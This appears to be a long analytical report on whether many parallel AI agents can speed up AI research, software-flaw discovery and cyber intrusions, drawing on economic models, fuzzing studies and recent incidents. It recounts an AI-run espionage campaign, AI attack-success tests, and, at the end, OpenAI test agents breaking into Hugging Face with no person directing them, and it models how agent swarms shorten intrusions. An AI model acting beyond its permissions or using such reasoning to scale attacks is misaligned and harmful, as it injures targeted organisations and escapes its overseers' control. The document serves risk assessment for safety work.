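More chips shorten each update because each chip processes fewer training examples. But the chips have to combine their results before the next update, just as they do when a model writes text. The company can also use more examples per update and make fewer updates, until the extra examples add little new information.

Most research compute seems to go to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. It also cites growth in the world's AI chips of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a list of experiments that takes a company a year today would take less than four months with next year's supply of chips, if the company keeps its share.

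AI systems that do research also run on chips that their experiments could use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for that share at any company.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold workforce

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, the copies run on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate.

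| Researcher | Effect on one past project | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent faster | 10 years of progress in 4–5 |
| 2 | 2–10 times faster | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8–11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 10 years in 3–4 |
| 5 | no estimate | 10 years in 1–2 |

Forethought summarises the answers as a 2- to 20-fold speedup in progress. By Amdahl's formula, a workforce 900 times larger would produce a speedup in that range if 5 to 50 percent of the work got no faster. Even a twofold speedup matters for safety, since Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at that level.

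Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that jobs were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. The fourth expected the first three years of progress to take less than four months but ten years' worth to take three or four years, so the speedup would be greatest early on. The fifth expected the speedup to grow, with three years of progress taking one year and ten years' worth taking one or two.

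Much of the disagreement was about how much more AI staff could get out of the same compute by thinking better. The researchers' estimates of how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI staff ran experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible ranged from 5 percent to ten times. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so fast programmers would help a lot. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. Another doubted that perfect choices of experiment would be much better than those that competent researchers already make.

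The sample is small and slanted. All five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much real research. Still, all five expected a speedup far below 900-fold, and none expected the wait for experiments to cancel the benefit of the extra labour.

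### Ways around the wait

Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion considers two sources of delay. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run, and each new generation of models may take months to train.

The report suggests several ways to get more from the same chips. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute. AI researchers could catch mistakes before a run starts and stop the run once the result is clear. They could work on prompting or fine-tuning, which need little compute, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

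But as compute grew in the past, researchers could find new easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate of how many times software capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. An explosion needs a value above 1, so the lower estimate no longer clearly favours one. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 does not account for this problem, because Tadepalli does not model shortages of compute for experiments or training.

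The report proposes using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The company can make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If it does this every generation, the runs take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and an endless series of them totals only 90 days. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

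The arithmetic is right, but each generation needs another 30-fold gain. The report estimates that efficiency now doubles every six months, and at that pace a 30-fold gain takes about two and a half years. Research would have to speed up a great deal before training runs could shrink this quickly, and the first runs would come before most of that speedup. So a training run of a month or two is a real delay for a company's first fully automated generation.

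### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this dispute with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one.

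The usual formula combines research compute K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5, every exponent becomes −1:

F = 1/(γ/K + (1 − γ)/L)

Now hold compute at K = 1 and raise labour from 1 to N:

F = 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/N)

This is Amdahl's formula with γ as the serial fraction. For any σ below one, unlimited labour raises research effort to at most γ^(−σ/(1 − σ)) times its original level. If σ is one or more, there is no limit. The table uses γ = 0.1.

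| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 146 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 501 | none |
| 2 | 816 | none |

These figures are for research effort, and the parallelization penalty would reduce the resulting speedup.

Compute differs from a serial step, even though the formula matches Amdahl's. With σ = 0.5 the limit is K/γ, so doubling the chips doubles the limit, but it would not shorten a step that takes a fixed time. Tadepalli's formula for tasks that only people can do also contains an elasticity, but it matches Amdahl's at σ = 0. For the same σ, his limit is higher because people can move from the automated tasks to the rest. A company's experiments already use all of its research compute, so there is none left to move to them.

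### One dataset and two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute.

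Their first version uses the formula above and gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, and gives σ = −0.10. In the model σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

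The versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but leading models use a thousand times as much of it, a training run of the leading size costs a hundred times more. Companies bought much more compute per employee over this period. In the first version, they were switching to an input that had become cheap. In the second, they kept paying for something whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if researchers could not do without it.

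If the first version were right, adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed the result. The result changed completely, which is evidence against the first version but does not show that the second is correct. The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for OpenAI in the same year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. A different ratio would not change σ if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

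The choice between the versions also affects Forethought's workarounds. If useful experiments have to be as large as the leading models, and companies use every efficiency gain to build more powerful models, better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments those companies can run. Extrapolating from small models would still help, provided AI researchers become better at it than human researchers are.

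Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if σ is above one and fairly implausible if it is below one. A safety question doesn't need such a strict test. With σ = 0.75, research effort has a ceiling, so labour alone can't sustain an explosion, but the table shows that a workforce a thousand times larger still raises research effort 146-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show which input is scarcer, but they would reveal little about σ, because a doubling is too small a change. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 percent with σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent with σ = 2, and few managers could estimate their own output precisely enough to tell these apart. Ten times the labour would raise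 research effort 1.8-fold with σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold with σ = 2. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of AI labour and compute, which could test differences that large.

### Weak links

The same disagreement exists about the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution well below one. They call each task a "weak link" because the scarcest task limits total output, even if machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else.

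Growth accelerates in Jones and Tonetti's model because automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. But if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

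Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research, contrasts this conclusion with Jones and Tonetti's.

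Both models allow an explosion, so the main question is how quickly the remaining tasks disappear. In Amdahl's formula, halving the serial fraction doubles the limit. If the share of tasks that need people halves every year, the limit is 32 times higher after five years, so a low limit today gives little reassurance about the future.

This reply works better for some bottlenecks than others. An AI can learn a task that people do now, and higher revenue can pay for chips that shorten a queue. But a training run is already automatic, so an AI can't shorten it by taking over human work. A company can still shorten it with better algorithms or more chips, within the limits described above.

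### Workplace evidence from 2026

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Something other than writing code evidently held releases back. As a rough illustration, if coding became 2.8 times as fast, nothing else changed, and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, then by Amdahl's formula coding made up about 36 percent of the original work. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as fast.

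However, the 180 percent is the largest effect reported, and each release may contain more than before. The figures also don't show whether the delay comes from a fixed wait or from a shortage of people to test and review the code. They cover software development in general, where few projects wait for training runs, so they are evidence that bottlenecks exist but don't show how large the one in AI research is.

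He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests, proposed changes to a codebase, rose to 2.09 times their earlier level in one firm. Bottlenecks before that stage therefore did not prevent a doubling. But pull requests are an intermediate output, and a firm can propose twice as many changes without improving its product any faster.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people at OpenAI had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. How much this limits the work depends on how long each intervention takes. If half of all six-hour tasks need ten minutes of help, one person can support about 72 agents, or 12 if the help takes an hour. The reported figure also leaves out failed tasks, which may have needed more help than anyone gave.

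Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index weights each category of work by staff time, so a month of waiting for a training run counts only if someone is working on the run. The share could therefore reach 100 percent even if training runs took as long as they do now. It is evidence about the human labour bottleneck, which seems to be easing quickly, but it is almost no evidence about the compute bottleneck.

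There is some evidence that models can choose better experiments, which Forethought's workarounds require. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. The comparison does not show how much compute the better decisions would save.

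### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Progress therefore sustains itself only if seven more points of capability at least triple research effort, which works out at about 15 percent per point.

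To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort would have grown by less than staff productivity. On these numbers, the loop does not yet sustain itself.

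But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return is rising. If productivity had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent return would be 19 percent per point. The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the fourfold figure would be enough. But research effort may recently have grown faster than they assume, because companies now run so many coding agents, and that would raise the threshold.

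A shortage of compute could also end an acceleration after it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, each using half of the total compute. If AI makes only one of them more efficient, overall efficiency can at most double. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs. Capability is then

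C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Starting from A = T, tripling A alone changes nothing, while tripling both raises C ninefold. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has in fact favoured large training runs, though not to this extreme. To the extent that it does, a company with thousands of excellent AI researchers would still have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from much of what they discover.

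## Searching for software flaws with many machines

Someone looking for flaws in software can usually try the next idea at once, while an AI researcher may wait weeks for a training run. One common method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it crash. In its simplest form, no input depends on the result of another, so thousands of machines can share the work almost perfectly. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source programs on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. Even so, adding machines soon yields few new flaws.

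### The exponential cost of new flaws

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much extra machines help. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from Google's OSS-Fuzz service | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
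| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | at least 96 hours | 10 |

The researchers simulated many machines instead of running each test on thousands of them. They took the record of a run and divided every time in it by the number of machines, so a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines share whatever they learn instantly and with no overhead.

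On that assumption, 512 machines need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in almost six hours. This follows directly from the way they rescaled the times. The second result is surprising and does not follow from the rescaling: within a fixed time, each further flaw requires exponentially more machines, because every doubling adds about the same number of new flaws. On three of the six programs in the last row, even repeated doubling did not keep revealing new behaviour at a steady rate.

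The explanation lies in how rare the remaining flaws are. Suppose each random input has a probability p of triggering a particular flaw. The chance of finding that flaw within n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability stays close to zero while n is much smaller than 1/p and gets close to one when n is much larger. A search with n inputs therefore finds roughly those flaws whose p is above 1/n, and doubling the number of inputs adds only the flaws whose p is between 1/(2n) and 1/n. A typical program seems to have a few flaws that are easy to trigger and many that are extremely hard. If about as many flaws have a p between 1/2,000 and 1/1,000 as between 1/2,000,000 and 1/1,000,000, and the same holds for other such ranges, every doubling finds about the same number of new flaws. Doublings do not find equal numbers if all flaws are equally hard to trigger, because a search big enough to find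 one would soon find the rest.

Suppose each doubling of the number of machines lets a search find one more flaw in a day. Then 1,024 machines, which is ten doublings, find ten more flaws in a day than a single machine does. Finding another ten in the same day would take more than a million machines. But 1,024 machines find any given easy flaw about 1,024 times sooner, so a flaw that takes one machine 17 hours takes them about a minute.

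The search has diminishing returns because the million machines, though they run all day, mostly trigger flaws that they have already found. It has no serial fraction, since no machine waits for another, and the total number of flaws found has no fixed ceiling as long as rarer flaws remain. Unlike in a chain of dependent steps, one machine at twice the speed does no better than two machines that share their results.

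Fuzzers gain much more from extra machines when they share their discoveries. In a preliminary experiment with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, those that did not share gained barely more from the extra machines than fuzzers that use no feedback.

Whoever searches first has an advantage, because the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new flaws found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding flaws, and that 2.5 million machines then find five more in a month. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. But this protects only programs that someone has already searched. If one machine finds two flaws in a day in a program no one has searched, 1,024 machines find 12 in that program in the same time, or 2,048 if they are spread across 1,024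 similar programs. Gustafson's law describes the second case, in which the job grows with the number of workers.

### Estimating what remains unfound

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to estimate how much a company has missed after fuzzing a program for a week without finding a vulnerability. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest can use the rare species caught to estimate how many species were missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, corresponds to a species.

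Write f₁ for the number of species that appeared exactly once in n inputs and f₂ for the number that appeared exactly twice. Two standard estimates are

chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁/n

number of species still unseen ≈ f₁²/(2f₂)

Suppose a million inputs have produced 500 different behaviours, 20 of them only once and ten of them twice. About 20 behaviours remain unseen, and the next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a new one. If none of the 500 was a vulnerability, the first vulnerability would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most about 1 in 50,000. That isn't very reassuring, since a fuzzer that runs a thousand inputs a second runs 50,000 in 50 seconds.

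Böhme tried such estimates on six security-critical programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate. However, modern fuzzers steer towards inputs that recently produced new behaviour, so their later inputs are not a random sample. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Böhme and others, which found that existing estimates significantly understated the remaining risk for such fuzzers. The estimates also cover only what the fuzzer could find in principle, so the 20 unseen behaviours don't include a flaw that never makes the program crash, even if it is obvious to someone reading the code.

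Shirai and colleagues studied what happens when fuzzing goes on for years. They analysed about 1.12 million short sessions on 878 open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, which tests most projects once a day. In the first session, fuzzing found a bug in 36 percent of projects. The share was 20 percent in the second session and first fell below 5 percent in the 26th. After that it stayed around 2.19 percent.

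If the programs had never changed, the exponential-cost rule would make the share roughly inversely proportional to the number of sessions. Starting from 36 percent, it would be 18 percent in the second session, 1.4 percent in the 26th and below 0.1 percent after 400. The actual share in the second session fits, but later shares were far higher than the rule predicts. The main reason is probably new code, which keeps the search from ever finishing while a program is in active development. An earlier study found that 77 percent of OSS-Fuzz bugs came from recent changes.

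Better targeting can reduce the number of machines needed. In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict on which days developers had introduced a vulnerability, and simulated extra fuzzing on the riskiest days. Their best strategy used about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions.

### Searching by reading the code

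Language models can look for flaws by reading code and reasoning about what it does. This suits logic bugs, which *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes as still hard for fuzzers because finding them requires understanding what the code means. A model might therefore find flaws that fuzzers would miss no matter how many machines ran them.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled this possibility before such systems were any good. In their model, the number of new flaws found per week after t weeks is

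R = C × t^(−α)

where C sets the initial rate and α measures how quickly the supply dries up. If α is above 1, the total approaches a limit. If α is below 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the search goes on. At exactly 1 it grows with the logarithm of time, which is Böhme and Falk's result.

Earlier experiments with very simple fuzzers gave α values between 2 and 4. α was about 0.4 for the whole group of people who submit flaws to bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports. Lohn and Jackson estimate C at about 85.5 for a simple fuzzer on one program and about 6 for a bug bounty group. With α = 3 for the fuzzer, their formula gives these totals, counted from the end of the first week.

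| Time | Flaws found by the fuzzer | Flaws found by the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 13 |
| 16 weeks | 43 | 43 |
| 1 year | 43 | 97 |
| 10 years | 43 | 416 |

In this model, adding searchers has the same effect as searching for longer. If the group searches a thousand times as much, it finds about 63 times as many flaws (1,000^0.6 ≈ 63), while the simple fuzzer finds almost no more. The exponent 1 − α plays the same role as the parallelization penalty λ in AI research. But the value α = 0.4 describes many different people, each with their own habits and tools, and a thousand copies of one model may not behave like them.

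*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how long models keep finding flaws. Seven models searched twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. Together they found 146 previously unknown flaws that still caused crashes in a version released nine months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 22 new flaws in its second million tokens of output and 43 in its third, so it was still speeding up when its budget ran out. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept submitting reports during their third million tokens but found only one and two new flaws, respectively.

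A result for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for the next. GPT-6 Sol must slow down eventually, but a search of three million tokens is too short to show when. Adding a language model to a fuzzer also doesn't always help. *AIJon* (2026) tested hints that a model had written to guide a fuzzer. With the hints, the fuzzer triggered 16 vulnerabilities sooner and 18 later than it did without them.

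### More copies of one model, or a different model

A searcher can miss a flaw through bad luck or because its method cannot find it. Running more copies of the same model helps only with bad luck. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can recognise 70 of them, with each copy having an even chance of finding each of those 70. One copy finds 35 on average, four copies find about 66, and a thousand find all 70, so another thousand add nothing. But a single copy of a different model that can recognise half of the remaining 30, also with an even chance, finds seven or eight of them on average.

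Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *HoF-Bench*. They work at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, and built the test from 95 publicly disclosed flaws that the company's own system had found. Ten small, cheap models each searched for the flaws four times, with and without a generated briefing on the code. On average, a single pass found 68 percent of what the same model found in four.

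| Search | Flaws found, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Four passes by the strongest model | 65 |
| One pass by each of the four leading models | 68 on average |
| Four passes by all ten models, with the briefing | 84 |

Using different models found only three more flaws than repeating the same model for an equal number of passes, which is a small difference in a test of this size. All ten models missed the same 11 flaws in 40 passes combined, so different models also share some blind spots. The search was easier than it would be in practice, because each model was told which files to examine. The test also can't include flaws that no AI system has found, so it probably understates how many the models would miss in an ordinary program.

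In the Windows experiment, differences between models mattered more. For 77 of 110 discoveries of unknown flaws, another model had already inspected the same piece of code but never reported a valid flaw there. More copies of the model that missed the flaw might have found it if the miss was bad luck, but the experiment doesn't show how often luck was the reason.

Other repeated tests suggest that luck plays a large part in some searches. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran the same scans five times. Of the known flaws that models found at least once, 85 percent turned up in all five runs. About half of the models' other reports, which may or may not describe real flaws, appeared in only one run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared the confirmed flaws from two runs of the same model. Of the flaws found in either run, between 35 and 83 percent appeared in both.

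The ecologists' reasoning also works for these overlaps. Suppose two runs each find 50 flaws. If the overlap is 35 percent, they find 74 different flaws, 26 of them in both runs. The second run found 26 of the first run's 50, so its own 50 are probably about 52 percent of all the flaws this model can find, which puts the total at about 96. If the overlap is 83 percent, the estimated total is 55, and the two runs have found nearly all of them. Both estimates are probably too low, because easy flaws tend to turn up in both runs. They also leave out any flaws the model cannot recognise.

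*VulnLLM-R* (2025) asked a model the same question several times and took a majority vote, but found little or no gain beyond 4 to 16 queries. When a crash can confirm each report, as with other answers that are easy to check, a majority vote understates what more copies can find.

Open-source software maintainers have received duplicate bug reports from people using the same few AI models. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the project's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He told people who had found a bug with AI tools that somebody else had probably found it too. These duplicates suggest that much of the extra searching repeats earlier work, but they don't show that the software is nearly free of flaws. *Agentic Fuzzing* describes a system that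 found new bugs in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, where Big Sleep, an earlier AI system from Google, had already found some.

### From a found flaw to an installed patch

In OSS-Fuzz, finding flaws was the slow part. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, although developers usually fixed bugs within about two days of detection. Language models have begun to reverse this, so that fixing flaws is becoming the slow part. Finding more flaws does not speed up the steps needed before a flaw stops being a danger. Someone has to confirm it, report it to the maintainers, write a patch and release it, and then every user has to install the patch.

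In spring 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software, and reported 1,596 verified vulnerabilities to maintainers in about nine weeks. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security company Tuskira's analysis of the response. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But the programme found about 25 flaws a day while maintainers visibly fixed 1.5, and only about 6 percent had a patch when Tuskira counted. At that pace, the remaining 1,500 would take about 1,000 days to fix. This probably exaggerates the delay, since some projects release fixes without announcing them and many reports had only just arrived.

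Smaller teams have the same problem. OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a published vulnerability. The others needed about as much expert attention, because it can be harder to prove that a flaw is harmless than that it is dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, says in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

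As with code review at Anthropic, the bottleneck is a shortage of people, so more experts could ease it. Companies and foundations announced at least five projects within about two months to help maintainers fix flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The US government started its own programme in July. AI models could also do some of the assessment, although Stenberg finds them still weak at judging whether a bug is a security risk.

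Installing patches takes longer than writing them. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, 78 percent of vulnerabilities already had a patch when they became public. For the rest, their fitted curves imply an average of about 29 days to write a patch and another 144 days for a system to install it. Writing patches instantly would cut the total from 173 days to 144, while halving the installation time would cut it to 101. These figures describe the years before AI agents, but Tuskira still estimates that a large company takes three to five months to go from a private report to an installed fix. Testing whether the patch breaks anything often takes two to six weeks of that time.

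A fix can also be delayed before it reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made in the main version of a program but not in the versions people run. Anyone can read such a fix and learn that the flaw exists. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues like these into working attacks, which leaves less time to release and install a patch.

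An attacker who finds a flaw does not have to wait for maintainers to write a patch or for millions of users to install it, although later stages of an intrusion may cause other delays. Slow patching therefore doesn't make a model that finds flaws any safer. If the model helps an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day, each week of patching gives the attacker another week to use the flaw.

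## Which stages of a cyber intrusion many agents can speed up

A flaw in a program gives an attacker at most a way into a network, and entry is only one of the four broad stages of an intrusion: surveying the target, entering the network, moving around inside it, and reaching the goal. Agents can share much of the work within a stage, but they often can't begin a stage until the previous one has succeeded.

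### Work within and between stages

Surveying means finding out which systems a target has and which of them can be reached from outside. Different agents can look at different systems without waiting for each other. But a target has a limited number of systems, so a thousand agents would soon be looking at the same ones.

Agents can try different ways into a target at the same time, and the whole group can use the first one that works. Some approaches require a person at the target to answer a message or approve a request, and adding agents doesn't make that person respond sooner.

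Movement inside the network has the most steps that depend on earlier ones. Each system an attacker gets into reveals others that might be reachable from it, so no agent can start on the third system before one has got into the second. But each system can reveal many others, and a large group of agents can try them all at once.

The length of the last stage depends on the attacker's goal. Copying one existing file may take a few minutes, while copying a very large archive is limited by the speed of the connection. A spy who wants plans that don't exist yet has to wait for someone to write them.

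| Stage | Work that agents can share | Earlier result it needs | Waits outside the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying | Almost all of it | None, or very little | Few |
| First entry | Separate attempts | Something to try | People who have to reply or approve |
| Movement inside | The alternatives at each step | Access to the previous system | The target's own schedules |
| Reaching the goal | Searching several systems | Access to the right systems | Connection speed, events that have not happened yet |

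Suppose that at each of the four stages a single agent needs 50 hours on average to find something that works, and then one hour to use it and pass on the result. The whole intrusion takes that agent 204 hours. If N agents search without repeating each other's attempts, the time in hours is

T(N) = 4 × (1 + 50/N)

Ten agents need 24 hours, 100 need 6, and 1,000 need 4.2. This is Amdahl's formula again, with 4 serial hours out of 204. But if one stage also has to wait two days for a reply from someone at the target, 1,000 agents need 52.2 hours. These durations are invented, and the formula overstates the speedup from large groups, since copies of one model tend to try the same things. The example still shows why more agents can greatly speed up an intrusion even when its steps must happen in order, because most of the time goes into searching for each step, and agents can divide that search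 among themselves.

### More targets at once

A group of agents can also attack more targets in the same time without finishing any one attack sooner. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the automated work ran from surveying to gathering data for removal, so it covered all four stages.

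If those percentages measure working time, the people in the group did the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the work. The same staff could then handle five to ten times as many targets as before. By Amdahl's formula, they could also finish a single target at most five to ten times as fast, even if Claude's share took no time. However, the percentages are Anthropic's own estimate and may not correspond to hours worked.

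People also had to approve certain steps before Claude continued. Suppose each target needs five approvals and an operator spends half an hour on each. That takes two and a half hours for one target and 75 hours for 30 targets, which is nearly two weeks of work for one full-time operator. Approval therefore delays each target modestly but seriously limits throughput, much as reviewing AI-written code does. The group could hire more operators, or stop requiring approval and accept more mistakes.

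### More attempts at one target

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

If each run has a 30 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

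1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

Each of the ten runs takes at least as long as a single run would. If each run has a 60 percent chance of success, three runs give a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

Ten runs are a small sample, so 3 successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 7 percent. At that rate, ten more runs would have only an even chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are also less independent than test runs, which can each start on a fresh copy of the network. Ten attempts on one company meet the same defenders, and a clumsy failure may alert them to the other nine. Breaking into a company's network may also require a step that the model can't do, in which case every run fails.

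If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30 percent success rate for the whole attack would require 96.3 percent at each step, and a 60 percent rate would require 98.4 percent. A small improvement at each step would thus double the number of complete attacks. Agents that share their progress could do even better, because when one fails at step 20, another can continue from there without repeating the first 19. Agents shared progress this way in a real intrusion in July 2026.

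### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, using about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Most transcripts were too long to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents. They warn that the agents doing the analysis made errors and may have made the attackers look better coordinated than they were.

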